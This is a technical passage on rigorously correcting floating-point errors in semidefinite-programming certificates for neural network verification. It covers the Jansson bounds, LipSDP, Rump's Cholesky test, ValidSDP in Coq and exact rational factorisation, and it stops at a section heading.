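None of this is special to neural networks. Jansson, Chaykin and Keil, in *Rigorous Error Bounds for the Optimal Value in Semidefinite Programming*, proved a version for any semidefinite program in the standard form

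```
p* = minimum of ⟨C, X⟩     subject to  ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ  and  X ⪰ 0,
```

where ⟨C, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Take any vector ỹ, however inaccurate, and form D = C − Σ ỹᵢAᵢ, which is the certificate matrix of this problem. Let D have s rows, let its smallest eigenvalue be at least −v, and suppose that no feasible X has an eigenvalue above some number x̄. Then

```
p* ≥ bᵀỹ − s · v · x̄.
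```

For every feasible X, ⟨C, X⟩ − bᵀỹ = ⟨D, X⟩ = Σₖ λₖ · qₖᵀXqₖ, where λₖ and qₖ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of D. Each qₖᵀXqₖ lies between 0 and x̄, each λₖ is at least −v, and there are s terms, so the sum is at least −s·v·x̄. Therefore p* ≥ bᵀỹ − s·v·x̄. A lower bound is the safe direction because the problem is a minimisation. For a verifier that maximises an output, the signs flip.

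When the problem has several matrix unknowns, each has its own v and x̄, and the losses add up. An ordinary nonnegative variable counts as a 1 × 1 matrix, and the corresponding entry of D is the multiplier of an inequality. The theorem therefore gives a second way to handle a negative multiplier, which is to keep it and loosen the bound to account for it. In the example above, keeping η = −2×10⁻⁸ on the constraint y ≥ 0 loosens the bound by 2×10⁻⁸, because y is at most 1.

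The theorem needs a finite x̄ unless v is zero, because if X can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny negative eigenvalue can make the bound wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. The two-by-two problem from the previous section, where an error of 10⁻⁹ halved the optimum, had a solution with an entry of 10⁹. x̄ has to come from knowledge of the problem rather than from the solver, whose X is only approximate.

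Combinatorial problems often provide an upper bound on the eigenvalues of any feasible X. *SDP-based bounds for graph partition via extended ADMM* (Wiegele and Zhao, 2022) considers splitting the vertices of a graph into equal groups of m, where no feasible X has an eigenvalue above m. It also sharpens the theorem of Jansson and colleagues by adding up only the negative eigenvalues of D instead of counting all s eigenvalues. *SOS-SDP* (2021), an exact solver for a clustering problem, applies the same kind of correction during its search, using an eigenvalue limit proved from the structure of the clustering matrices.

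For a second type of partition problem, with a weight limit per group, Wiegele and Zhao have no such bound on the largest eigenvalue of the true solution. They suggest using 1.1 times the largest eigenvalue of the solver's own X, provided the solution is accurate to about 10⁻⁵. This is reasonable in practice, but it is not a proof, because it estimates the size of the true solution from the solution being checked. In their experiments on this problem, they instead keep the solver's positive semidefinite matrix fixed and solve a linear program for the remaining multipliers. That linear program may have no solution, and a floating-point solver satisfies its equations only approximately, so its result also needs a rigorous check.

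In neural network verification, the activation bounds supply x̄. On a true run the moment matrix is zzᵀ, whose only nonzero eigenvalue is ‖z‖², which is at most R². But setting x̄ = R² in the theorem makes the correction larger than necessary. With 1,000 activations in [0, 10] and a violation of 10⁻⁸, s·v·x̄ is about 1, while vR² is about 10⁻³. The factor s can be dropped because the activation bounds limit the trace, which is the sum of all eigenvalues, and not only the largest one. *Suboptimality bounds for trace-bounded SDPs enable a faster and scalable low-rank SDP* (2024) explains that, for semidefinite programs in general, a known limit on the trace of X turns the certificate side into a problem without a matrix constraint, so any multipliers give a valid bound.

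x̄ need not hold for every feasible X. *Improving ADMMs for Solving Doubly Nonnegative Programs through Dual Factorization* (2019) requires it only for one optimal solution, and *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices* (2007) only for some feasible solutions that come arbitrarily close to the optimum. A safety claim requires even less. It concerns real runs of the network, so R² has to cover only those, not the other matrices that the relaxation allows.

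### What the correction costs in practice

Jansson and colleagues implemented their theorems in VSDP, a MATLAB package that runs after an ordinary solver and checks its output. One function computes a rigorous lower bound on the optimum from the approximate multipliers, another computes a rigorous upper bound from the approximate moment matrix, and a third tries to prove that a problem has no solution. All three use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds outwards. The problem data may also be intervals, which suits a verifier because its M already contains rounding errors from assembly.

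They tested the method on SDPLIB, a standard collection of semidefinite programs, with SDPT3 as the solver. VSDP found a rigorous lower bound for all 85 problems. This bound is the one that matters for verification, since it comes from the multipliers. Computing it took a median of 4.5% of the solver's time, while the upper bound took 2.4 times as long as the solver. Where both bounds were finite, their relative difference was typically within 4.9×10⁻⁷.

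Of the 85 problems, 32 are ill-posed, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the data can make them infeasible. VSDP returned an infinite upper bound for all 32, but SDPT3 finished without a warning on 27 of them. On another small problem with a true optimum of 9, the solver ended normally and returned 8.9004, while VSDP computed a correct lower bound of 8.9990.

The method also worked on larger problems, though less precisely. SDPT3 ran out of memory on thetaG51, which has 6,910 equations and a matrix of 1,001 rows, so SDPA was used instead. SDPA took 3,688 seconds, and computing the lower bound took another 45. The optimum lies between the rigorous bounds of −349.00 and −344.06, which differ by 1.4%.

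These times are for runs without any prior bound x̄, where VSDP has to find multipliers whose matrix is truly positive semidefinite. If the first matrix has a negative eigenvalue, VSDP replaces C by C − εI and solves again, with a larger ε each time it fails. A second solve can easily take longer than the first, which is presumably why the lower bound on the problem control9 took 636 seconds after a 239-second solve. Härter and colleagues repeated the SDPLIB test with four solvers and found that the lower bound typically took 1% of the solving time after SDPT3 or SDPA, but 126% after SeDuMi and 155% after CSDP. Their explanation is that SDPT3 and SDPA tend to end strictly inside the feasible region on the certificate side, while SeDuMi and CSDP tend to do so on the moment side.

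In a 3 × 3 example from the VSDP manual, the exact optimum is −0.5 and the optimal X has a largest eigenvalue of about 5,000. SeDuMi ended without a warning and reported −0.4999989 on the certificate side, which is not a valid lower bound because it is 1.1×10⁻⁶ above the optimum. Given the prior bound x̄ = 10⁵, VSDP corrected it to −0.50004 without solving the problem again. The loss is proportional to x̄, so x̄ = 5,001 would have given about −0.5000008. The problem has feasible solutions with arbitrarily large eigenvalues, so even x̄ = 10⁵ is valid only in the weaker form of the theorem, where x̄ covers solutions near the optimum. With SDPA as the solver, VSDP returned a valid but useless lower bound of −∞ for the same problem.

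The online manual repeats the example with a newer version. In VSDP's *Semidefinite Programming*, the program had no prior bound, so it solved the problem a second time and proved a bound of −0.5000036. In VSDP's *A Priori Bounds*, it had a prior bound, skipped the second solve and proved a bound of −0.500087. The prior bound saved time but made the result less accurate, as is usual. Both approaches can handle problems with millions of variables. VSDP's *Numerical Results* lists rigorous bounds for electronic-structure problems with up to 2 million variables, including a separate lower bound based on eigenvalue limits the developers derived beforehand.

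### Lipschitz certificates

Some certificates cover every possible input, so no box limits ‖z‖. The main example is a bound on the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L such that moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a semidefinite program that proves an upper bound √ρ on L.

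Consider one hidden layer, f(x) = W₁φ(W₀x + b₀) + b₁, and two inputs that differ by Δx. The neurons' inputs then differ by Δs = W₀Δx, and their outputs by some Δy. The slope of the ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so Δyᵢ(Δsᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0 for each neuron. With a multiplier Tᵢ ≥ 0 for each of these inequalities, and T as the diagonal matrix of the multipliers,

```
ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖W₁Δy‖² = ζᵀMζ + 2 Σ Tᵢ Δyᵢ(Δsᵢ − Δyᵢ),     ζ = (Δx, Δy),

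         ⎡  ρI        −W₀ᵀT     ⎤
    M =  ⎢                      ⎥
         ⎣ −TW₀    2T − W₁ᵀW₁   ⎦
```

If M ⪰ 0, the left side is nonnegative, and since W₁Δy is the change in the output, √ρ is a Lipschitz bound. (LipSDP itself uses the opposite sign, as DeepSDP does.)

Now let the smallest eigenvalue of M be at least −v. The left side is then at least −v(‖Δx‖² + ‖Δy‖²). There is no fixed limit on ‖Δy‖, but there is a relative one. A slope of at most 1 means that ‖Δy‖ ≤ ‖Δs‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖·‖Δx‖, where ‖W₀‖ is the largest singular value of W₀. The error therefore grows no faster than ‖Δx‖², and a slightly larger ρ absorbs it:

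```
‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² ≤ (ρ + v(1 + ‖W₀‖²)) · ‖x − x′‖².
```

For the single neuron, all weights are 1, and M is positive semidefinite when T = 1 and ρ = 1. If the solver returns ρ = 1 − 2×10⁻⁸, the smallest eigenvalue is about −10⁻⁸, the factor 1 + ‖W₀‖² is 2, and the repaired ρ is 1 again. Any proven upper bound on ‖W₀‖ works in place of ‖W₀‖, such as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is easy to compute and round up.

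In deeper networks the factor gains one term per hidden layer, 1 + ‖W₀‖² + ‖W₀‖²‖W₁‖² and so on. With four hidden layers and weight matrices of norm 3, the factor is 7,381, so a violation of 10⁻⁸ raises ρ by 7×10⁻⁵. That is still small, but the factor grows exponentially with depth.

The repair does not help if the constraint itself is false. The most accurate variant of LipSDP also allowed multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, so that T is no longer diagonal. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a counterexample to this variant, a network that approximates a cosine. Its true Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the matrix inequality holds with ρ arbitrarily close to zero.

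A network with two ReLUs shows the same failure. Let f(x) = max(0, x + 1) − max(0, x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 0. The coupled constraint would require

```
(Δy₁ − Δy₂) · ((Δs₁ − Δs₂) − (Δy₁ − Δy₂)) ≥ 0.
```

Both neurons receive the same change in x, so Δs₁ = Δs₂ and the left side is −(Δy₁ − Δy₂)², which is negative whenever the output changes. With the multiplier of this false constraint equal to 1, M is exactly positive semidefinite for every ρ ≥ 0, and the certificate wrongly implies that f is constant. The correction adds nothing because v is zero. DeepSDP's constraint on pairs of neurons is sound because it compares two neurons within one run, whereas LipSDP's compares changes between two runs. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) states LipSDP only with diagonal, nonnegative T.

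### When the correction is too large

Loose activation bounds are the most likely cause of a large correction. Suppose a network has four hidden layers of 100 neurons whose outputs never exceed 10. If the verifier used this limit, R² would be about 40,000 and the correction for a violation of 10⁻⁸ would be 4×10⁻⁴. But if it propagates intervals through the layers and the computed limits grow tenfold per layer, from 10 to 10,000, then R² is about 10¹⁰ and the correction is 101, nearly all of it from the last layer. Rescaling the coordinates helps if the violation lies outside the coordinates with wide bounds. Otherwise the verifier needs tighter activation bounds, which must be proven because a limit that is too small makes R² too small.

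With very wide or infinite limits, it may be better to avoid using R². Jansson and colleagues advise setting x̄ to infinity when the only known limit is unreasonably large. For a verifier, this means asking the solver for M ⪰ εI, with ε a little larger than the expected violation, so that M is still positive semidefinite when the solver slightly misses this stricter target. For the single neuron, this raises the best provable bound to 1 + 3ε, the same increase as adding εR². The method also requires that some multipliers make M positive definite.

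Even a modest correction can exceed the slack. A classifier's claim has d = 0, so the proof succeeds only if the solver finds a bound below −vR². With 1,000 activations in [0, 10] and v = 10⁻⁸, the correction vR² is about 0.001, so a solver bound of −0.0005 does not prove the label safe, though it may well be. In a search for the largest certifiable perturbation, the verifier can try a slightly smaller perturbation, where the slack is larger.

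Some verifiers fix d = 0 and use the solver only to check whether suitable multipliers exist. If M then has any violation, the corrected bound is vR², which is positive, so the proof fails however safe the network is. Minimising d instead makes the solver find whatever slack there is, which can offset the correction.

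## How is positive definiteness checked when the arithmetic itself rounds?

The correction d + vR² needs a number v for which the smallest eigenvalue of M is provably at least −v. Most programs compute v with a library's eigenvalue routine, but that routine rounds just as the solver does.

### What an eigenvalue routine guarantees

The standard routines for symmetric matrices are backward stable, which means that their results are, almost exactly, the true eigenvalues of a slightly different matrix M + E. For a matrix with n rows,

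```
‖E‖ ≤ p(n) · u · ‖M‖,
```

where ‖M‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue and p(n) is a modestly growing function of n. Adding E to a symmetric matrix moves no eigenvalue by more than ‖E‖, so each computed eigenvalue lies within p(n)·u·‖M‖ of a true one. With ‖M‖ = 100 and p(n) = n = 1,000, the error is at most about 10⁻¹¹.

A computed smallest eigenvalue of −10⁻⁸ therefore almost certainly reflects a real violation, and +10⁻⁶ is strong evidence of a real margin. Closer to zero, the sign is uninformative because the error scales with the largest eigenvalue, not the smallest. For the single neuron at d = 1, the smallest eigenvalue of M is exactly 0, and a routine may return a tiny number of either sign.

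Even a computed value far from zero doesn't prove positive definiteness. Textbooks usually don't give an explicit formula for p(n), and their analysis covers the algorithm, not every tuned implementation. For a similar reason, Rump doesn't use library functions such as the exponential as they are in a proof. He believes today's libraries compute them almost perfectly, but nobody has proved that they are this accurate. A proof can rely on the basic operations because the IEEE 754 standard specifies the result of each one.

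A program can turn the routine's output into a proof. It puts the computed eigenvectors into a matrix V and the computed eigenvalues, with negative ones set to zero, into a diagonal matrix Λ. Then VΛVᵀ is exactly positive semidefinite however inaccurate V is, so the violation of M is at most ‖M − VΛVᵀ‖, which interval arithmetic can bound. This takes a full eigenvalue decomposition and some matrix products, but another method needs less computation.

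### Rump's test

The cheaper way uses the Cholesky factorisation, which writes M as RᵀR with R upper triangular. It works through the columns from left to right:

```
rᵢⱼ = (mᵢⱼ − Σₖ₍ₖ<ᵢ₎ rₖᵢ rₖⱼ) / rᵢᵢ      for i < j
rⱼⱼ = √( mⱼⱼ − Σₖ₍ₖ<ⱼ₎ rₖⱼ² )
```

In exact arithmetic, Cholesky factorization takes square roots of only positive numbers exactly when M is positive definite. If M isn't positive semidefinite, the algorithm reaches a zero or negative number and stops.

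Rounding can let a Cholesky factorisation finish on a matrix that is not positive definite. For the single neuron with γ = 1/2, λ = 1 and d = 1, the exact value under the last square root is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. In double precision, with each operation rounded separately, the two halves come out slightly too small and the result is 2.2×10⁻¹⁶, so the factorisation succeeds on a singular matrix. Lowering d to 1 − 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ makes the claim false. The exact value under the root is then about −1.1×10⁻¹⁶, but the computed value is 0, so all the square roots are still real.

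The error is tiny, though, and one can bound it in advance. Rump (2006), in *Verification of Positive Definiteness*, uses this for a test that needs one ordinary factorisation:

```
1.  c  ≥  (n+1)·u·trace(M) / (1 − 2(n+1)·u)  +  a minute term for underflow
2.  M̃  =  M with every diagonal entry lowered by at least c
3.  run floating-point Cholesky on M̃
4.  if every square root is real, M is positive definite
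```

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. A program has to round c up and the lowered diagonal down. It can do this without changing the processor's rounding mode by subtracting a slightly larger multiple of u from each result.

The proof has three steps. Let R̃ be the computed factor, with columns r̃ⱼ.

The rounding errors in the formulas above add up to at most about (n+1)·u·‖r̃ᵢ‖·‖r̃ⱼ‖ in entry (i, j) of M̃ − R̃ᵀR̃. This holds for any order of the additions, so a program can use a fast library routine that rearranges them, as long as the routine does the standard operations in one working precision.

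For each column r̃ⱼ, ‖r̃ⱼ‖² is at most slightly more than the diagonal entry m̃ⱼⱼ, so Σ‖r̃ⱼ‖² is at most slightly more than the trace. The entries of the error matrix are at most (n+1)·u·‖r̃ᵢ‖·‖r̃ⱼ‖ in absolute value, so its norm is at most (n+1)·u·Σ‖r̃ⱼ‖², which is at most c.

R̃ᵀR̃ is exactly positive semidefinite for any R̃, since vᵀR̃ᵀR̃v = ‖R̃v‖² ≥ 0. So the smallest eigenvalue of M̃ is above −c. The diagonal entries of M are larger than those of M̃ by at least c, so the smallest eigenvalue of M is above zero.

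For n = 1,000 and a trace of 1,000, the shift is 1,001 × 1.1×10⁻¹⁶ × 1,000, or about 1.1×10⁻¹⁰, roughly a hundredth of a typical solver violation. The false claim y ≤ 1 − 2×10⁻⁸ from earlier cannot pass, because its M has an eigenvalue of −6.7×10⁻⁹ and the shift for a 3 × 3 matrix with trace 2 is about 9×10⁻¹⁶.

### What a failed test means

If the factorisation breaks down, M may still be positive definite, but Rump also proves a converse that limits what the test can miss. When Cholesky breaks down on M̃, the smallest eigenvalue of M̃ is below c, so the smallest eigenvalue of M is below about 2c. Any matrix M whose smallest eigenvalue is above about 2c therefore always passes. In the example with 1,000 rows, 2c is 2.2×10⁻¹⁰.

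An arbitrarily small change to a singular positive semidefinite matrix can give it a negative eigenvalue, so Rump's test checks only for positive definiteness and can never certify a singular M. M is singular at the best provable bound, so the test can only prove a looser one. For the single neuron, the difference is tiny. With d = 1 + 10⁻¹⁴, the smallest eigenvalue is about 3.3×10⁻¹⁵, which is more than 2c, so the test passes and proves that y ≤ 1.00000000000001.

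A variant of the test adds a suitable c to each diagonal entry of M. If Cholesky still fails, M must have a negative eigenvalue. This rules out the current multipliers, but others may still prove the claim.

### Keeping the shift small

The shift grows with the trace, so one huge diagonal entry can make the test fail. If the trace is 10⁶ instead of 1,000, perhaps because a single multiplier is very large, the shift for n = 1,000 rises to 1.1×10⁻⁷, which exceeds the margin of many certificates.

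Scaling usually helps. If D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, DMD is positive definite exactly when M is. Rump uses powers of two for the diagonal entries of D, so that the multiplications are exact, and chooses them so that every diagonal entry of DMD lies between 1/4 and 1. Domes and Neumaier give an example in *Rigorous Enclosures of Ellipsoids and Directed Cholesky Factorizations*. Their 4 × 4 matrix is positive definite by construction, but its smallest eigenvalue is about 5×10⁻¹⁵ and its largest is about 5×10²¹ times bigger. Two rigorous tests fail on it. Scaling reduces the ratio between these eigenvalues by a factor of a million, and one of the two tests then succeeds.

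Unlike Rump's test, Domes and Neumaier's two tests produce an explicit record of the proof, a factor R for which M − RᵀR is guaranteed to be positive semidefinite. One computes an approximate R and then checks that the diagonal of M − RᵀR outweighs the other entries, which makes the matrix positive semidefinite. The other directs the rounding during the factorisation.

Zeros in M also allow a smaller shift. The factor n + 1 in the shift accounts for n − 1 products in computing each entry of R, and a sparse matrix needs far fewer. Rump replaces n + 1 in column j with tⱼ + 2, where tⱼ is the number of positions from the column's first nonzero entry down to the diagonal. On his test matrices, mostly from structural engineering, the simple shift was a median of 241 times the sharpest bound in his theorem, and the refined shift a median of 22 times.

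DeepSDP's matrices have this kind of structure when the verifier leaves out constraints on pairs of neurons in different layers. Each neuron's constraint then involves only its own layer, the layer before and the constant 1. With 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons and 100 inputs, M has 2,101 rows. If the constant comes last, no column except the last has a nonzero entry more than 199 rows above the diagonal, and the factor for those columns falls from 2,102 to at most 201.

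The check takes little computation compared with solving the program. Cholesky takes about n³/3 operations on a full matrix, or 330 million for 1,000 rows, and an interior-point solver factorises matrices of this size at every iteration. On a 1.2 GHz laptop, Rump tested a sparse matrix with 10,974 rows in 1.1 seconds and one with 90,449 rows in 101 seconds. In each of his timings, the rigorous part added less than 1% to the factorisation time.

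### From yes or no to a number

If the test succeeds on M − σI, it proves that the smallest eigenvalue of M is above σ. When σ is negative, this gives a proven bound v = −σ on the violation, which the correction in the previous section requires.

Bisection finds a good σ by starting with one value that is certain to pass, such as minus the largest row sum of |M|, and one that is certain to fail, then repeatedly halving the gap. Rump used the test for positive definiteness to raise the lower limit and the test for a negative eigenvalue to reduce the upper limit. The two limits agreed to a median of more than seven digits. On two matrices with 90,449 rows, they did not determine the sign of the smallest eigenvalue. Those eigenvalues were around 10⁻¹⁰ for a matrix of norm 1, which is below what the method can resolve at that size.

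A verifier can avoid repeated bisection by subtracting a safety margin of 3c from the eigenvalue routine's estimate and running the test once. For a violation of 10⁻⁸ in the matrix with 1,000 rows, this gives a proven v of about 1.03×10⁻⁸. Compared with using the unproven estimate, this takes one extra factorisation and makes the correction 3% larger.

For the false claim about the single neuron, σ = −6.67×10⁻⁹ passes the test, and the correction then gives a proven bound of 1.00000000001.

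### Errors in M before the test begins

The test applies to the matrix M̂ stored in memory, which differs slightly from the theorem's matrix M because assembling M involves rounding.

Interval arithmetic can account for the difference between M and M̂. It encloses M using M̂ and a radius matrix whose entries bound those of |M − M̂|. The eigenvalues of M and M̂ differ by at most the norm of the radius matrix, so the check only needs to subtract that norm from the diagonal along with c. Rump proves that if the check succeeds, every symmetric matrix within the radius is positive definite, including the true M.

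The norm of a nonnegative symmetric matrix is at most its largest row sum, which is easy to compute and round up. If each entry of the 403 × 403 DeepSDP matrix is a sum of 100 products whose absolute values add up to 10, rounding can shift an entry by about 10⁻¹³, and the row sums of these error bounds are about 4.5×10⁻¹¹. This is more than the Cholesky shift of 1.8×10⁻¹¹ for a trace of 403, but both are small compared with a solver violation of 10⁻⁸.

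The radius does not account for dependence between the entries' errors, so the test may reject a positive definite matrix. Deciding exactly whether every symmetric matrix within given limits is positive definite is NP-hard. The limits here are so narrow that these false rejections hardly matter.

Running the factorisation itself in interval arithmetic would be a mistake, because the intervals can widen until they are useless. Each operation allows for the worst case over its inputs and ignores the dependence between them. Rump argues in his survey that the closely related interval version of Gaussian elimination fails even on small, well-behaved random matrices. It is more efficient to use interval arithmetic only to build M, and to cover the rounding errors in the factorisation with an error bound known in advance.

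Activation bounds need the same care, since no test on M can detect one that is too tight. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, 0.1x + 0.7) for x in [−1, 1], with 0.1 and 0.7 stored in double precision. Its largest output is the exact sum of the two stored numbers. Double-precision addition rounds this sum down to 0.7999999999999999, which is 2.8×10⁻¹⁷ too low. A verifier that uses this value as the upper bound u therefore excludes an output the neuron can produce.

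One such rounding error has a negligible effect, about 2×10⁻¹⁷ times the multiplier of the constraint. But errors pass from layer to layer, where the weights can magnify them, and their size is unknown until it is computed. Rounding the lower bounds l down and the upper bounds u up at every step removes the problem. The input box also needs directed rounding, since a pixel limit such as 2/255 has no exact floating-point form, and so do R² and the final sum d + vR².

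### Iterative estimates err in the unsafe direction

For very large matrices, a factorisation may take too much memory or time. The usual substitute is an iterative method such as Lanczos, which only multiplies M by vectors. It builds up a small set of vectors and looks for the combination v that minimises

```
vᵀMv / vᵀv.
```

The smallest eigenvalue is the minimum of the Rayleigh quotient over all nonzero vectors, so the quotient at any particular vector is either exact or too high. Lanczos therefore approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above, and stopping it early understates or misses any violation. This happens even in exact arithmetic, and rounding adds further error.

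A slightly inaccurate eigenvector can give an eigenvalue estimate with the wrong sign. For the false claim y ≤ 1 − 2×10⁻⁸, the eigenvector of the negative eigenvalue is almost exactly (1, 1, 1). At v = (1, 1, 1.0002), the quadratic form ½(1 − y)² + ½(x − y)² − 2×10⁻⁸ equals 4×10⁻⁸ − 2×10⁻⁸ = 2×10⁻⁸. Dividing by ‖v‖² ≈ 3 gives an estimate of +6.7×10⁻⁹, but the true eigenvalue is −6.7×10⁻⁹.

Lanczos users often check the residual ‖Mv − θv‖, where θ is the estimate and v has length 1. If the residual is small, some eigenvalue of M must lie close to θ, but it may not be the smallest one. A random starting vector makes it unlikely that the method misses the smallest eigenvalue by much, and theorems bound the probability, but it can still happen.

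Lanczos is good for rejecting certificates because a single vector v with vᵀMv < 0, evaluated with rigorous rounding, proves that M isn't positive semidefinite. Accepting a certificate requires a lower bound on every eigenvalue, which still takes a factorisation, perhaps a sparse one, or a cruder test such as checking that each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

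### Asking the solver for a margin

Rump's test succeeds only if M has a margin, which minimising d tends to use up. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, build the margin into the problem. Roux (2025), in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, describes the procedure for sums of squares.

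As before, the solver looks for X ⪰ 0 with p = zᵀXz, where p is the polynomial and z its vector of monomials. The coefficients of zᵀXz match those of p only up to some error δ, so p = zᵀ(X + E)z holds exactly for some matrix E with entries of magnitude at most δ. If X has n rows, the norm of E is at most nδ, so X + E is positive definite whenever X − nδI is. Interval arithmetic bounds δ, and Rump's test then proves that X − nδI is positive definite, without computing E.

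This check often fails when applied directly to a solver's output, because X is too close to singular. The fix, which Roux calls padding, is to require X − nδI ⪰ 0 in the problem given to the solver. The actual δ is known only after the solver finishes, but the solver's stopping tolerance gives an upper estimate. For n = 1,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the padding is 10⁻⁵, so the shift of about 10⁻¹⁰ for rounding in the Cholesky test is negligible.

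The procedure is simpler for a network certificate because M is rebuilt from the multipliers, which leaves no coefficients to match. The verifier requires M ⪰ εI, as in the previous section, and can choose ε from the solver's tolerance. For the single neuron, each entry of M − εI may differ from the solver's positive definite Z by up to 1.5×10⁻⁸, which can lower the smallest eigenvalue by as much as 4.5×10⁻⁸. With ε = 5×10⁻⁸, the rebuilt M is positive definite whenever the solver has actually met its tolerance, and the bound becomes 1 + 1.5×10⁻⁷.

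In a larger network with 403 rows and a mismatch of 2×10⁻⁸ per entry, ε would have to be 8×10⁻⁶ to cover the worst case. If all 402 variables lie in [−5, 5], R² is 10,051 and the bound may rise by 0.08. The actual violation is often far smaller, so it is better to start with a small ε and enlarge it if the test fails. A poor guess requires another solve but can't produce a false proof.

Martin-Dorel and Roux (2023), in *ValidSDP*, say that the numerical check almost never works when no multipliers make M positive definite. Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata (2024), in *Certifying solutions of degenerate semidefinite programs*, study such cases and note that some semidefinite programs have only solutions with irrational entries, which floating-point matrices cannot represent exactly.

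### Running the test inside a proof assistant

The test is a program that could contain bugs, and the proof of its theorem has pages of inequalities in which it is easy to make a mistake. Érik Martin-Dorel and Roux addressed both risks using Coq (now named Rocq), a proof assistant in which people write proofs in full detail and a small core checks every step. The proof of Rump's theorem, including its error analysis, takes about six pages on paper and 5,100 lines in Coq.

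Their tool, ValidSDP, also runs the check inside Coq. Its checking function takes a polynomial and a solver's matrix, bounds the mismatch between them in exact rational arithmetic, runs the shifted floating-point Cholesky factorisation and returns true or false. A Coq theorem states that if the function returns true, the polynomial is nonnegative everywhere, so Coq only has to evaluate the function to prove a particular inequality. The semidefinite solver runs outside Coq, and the proof doesn't depend on its correctness.

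The 2017 version was slow because it imitated floating-point numbers with integers, which is typically about a thousand times slower than using the processor directly. ValidSDP commonly took ten to fifty times as long as the same procedure written in OCaml without a proof. Coq has given direct access to the processor's floating-point operations since January 2020, and Roux reports that individual operations became about a hundred times faster.

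Martin-Dorel and Roux compared ValidSDP with other tools on 42 polynomial problems, at least three of which are false and so have no proof. One of these tools, by Monniaux and Corbineau, rounds the solver's answer to exact fractions and finishes the proof in rational arithmetic. The table gives total times in seconds, including the solver, with a limit of 900 seconds.

| Problem (variables, degree) | Unverified OCaml version, 2023 | ValidSDP, 2017 | ValidSDP, 2023 | Monniaux and Corbineau |
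|---|---|---|---|---|
| schwefel (3, 4) | 0.95 | 5.67 | 3.70 | 2.45 |
| heart (8, 4) | 3.18 | 37.99 | 16.67 | 268.75 |
| ex8_d4 (2, 8) | 0.87 | 10.53 | 7.52 | 15.72 |
| ex5_d8 (3, 16) | 203.06 | 324.29 | 353.70 | no proof |
| fs890 (6, 4) | no proof | no proof | no proof | 7.78 |

In the 2023 results, ValidSDP proved 29 of the 42 problems and the rational tool proved 20. The rational tool's times come from runs that Coq did not check, so the timing comparison favours it. The two tools take similar time on small problems, but on large ones the fractions grow so long that exact arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. However, only the rational tool solved fs890, and rational checks can prove inequalities that hold with no margin, which a floating-point check can't.

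None of the 42 problems comes from a neural network, and their matrices are fairly small. A polynomial of degree 16 in three variables, like ex5_d8, needs a matrix with 165 rows. Factorising a network certificate with 1,000 rows would take about 220 times as many operations. ValidSDP checks positive definiteness with a separate verified function that works on any symmetric floating-point matrix, so the main obstacles to using it for networks are probably running time and the need for a verified construction of M from the weights.

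## When can the certificate be made exact, and who can check it?

Making a network certificate exact takes little extra work. Every finite floating-point number is a whole number times a power of two, so the stored weights and the solver's multipliers are already exact fractions. A multiplier that prints as 0.1, for example, is 3602879701896397/2⁵⁵. The multipliers also don't have to satisfy any equations. As long as those on inequality constraints are nonnegative, any choice gives a matrix M for which the S-procedure's identity holds. A program that uses fractions can therefore build M from the weights and multipliers without error. The previous section needed intervals only because the matrix in memory, M̂, differed slightly from M.

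The other ingredients are also exact fractions, including activation bounds with outward rounding and an input limit such as 2/255.

### Factorising M in fractions

The exact counterpart of the Cholesky factorisation is M = LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. It takes no square roots, so rational entries stay rational. The entries of D are the pivots, and each is the value left in a diagonal entry of M after the earlier rows have been eliminated. M is positive semidefinite exactly when no pivot is negative and every zero pivot has only zeros left in its row.

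For the single neuron y = max(0, x) on [−1, 1], take the rows in the order x, y, 1 and the multipliers γ = 1/2 and λ = 1:

```
pivot for x:   γ                        =  1/2
pivot for y:   λ − λ²/(4γ)              =  1/2
pivot for 1:   d − γ − (1/2)² / (1/2)   =  d − 1
```

At d = 1.01 the pivots are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/100, so the claim y ≤ 1.01 has an exact proof. At d = 1 the last pivot is 0 and no nonzero entries remain in its row, so the program accepts the best possible bound, y ≤ 1, which Rump's floating-point test can't do. At d = 1 − 2×10⁻⁸, the false claim from earlier sections, the last pivot is −2×10⁻⁸, so the program rejects the matrix.

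The proof at d = 1 depends on having exactly the right multipliers. For other positive values with λ < 4γ, setting the last pivot to zero gives the smallest provable bound:

```
d = γ + γ / (λ(4γ − λ))
```

With γ = 0.5001 and λ = 1, this is 1 + 1/25,010,000, or about 1.00000004. An error of 10⁻⁴ in γ raises it by only 4×10⁻⁸, because the increase grows with the square of the error. The invented solver output from the first section, γ = 0.5000000021 and λ = 1.0000000009, proves every d down to about 1 + 1.4×10⁻¹⁷. That includes the accompanying value d = 1.0000000005, which therefore needs no adjustment.

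The alternative output, d = 0.9999999995, fails with a last pivot of −5×10⁻¹⁰, but it is easy to repair. Only the corner entry of M contains d, so subtracting the last pivot from d sets that pivot to zero without changing the others. The bound becomes 1 + 1.4×10⁻¹⁷ without using R². This works whenever the other pivots are positive. In a larger network, a small error in the multipliers can make one of the other pivots negative, and changing d cannot fix it. The verifier must then add the extra multipliers tᵢ on the activation bounds, as described earlier, which it can do in fractions.

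### The price of long fractions

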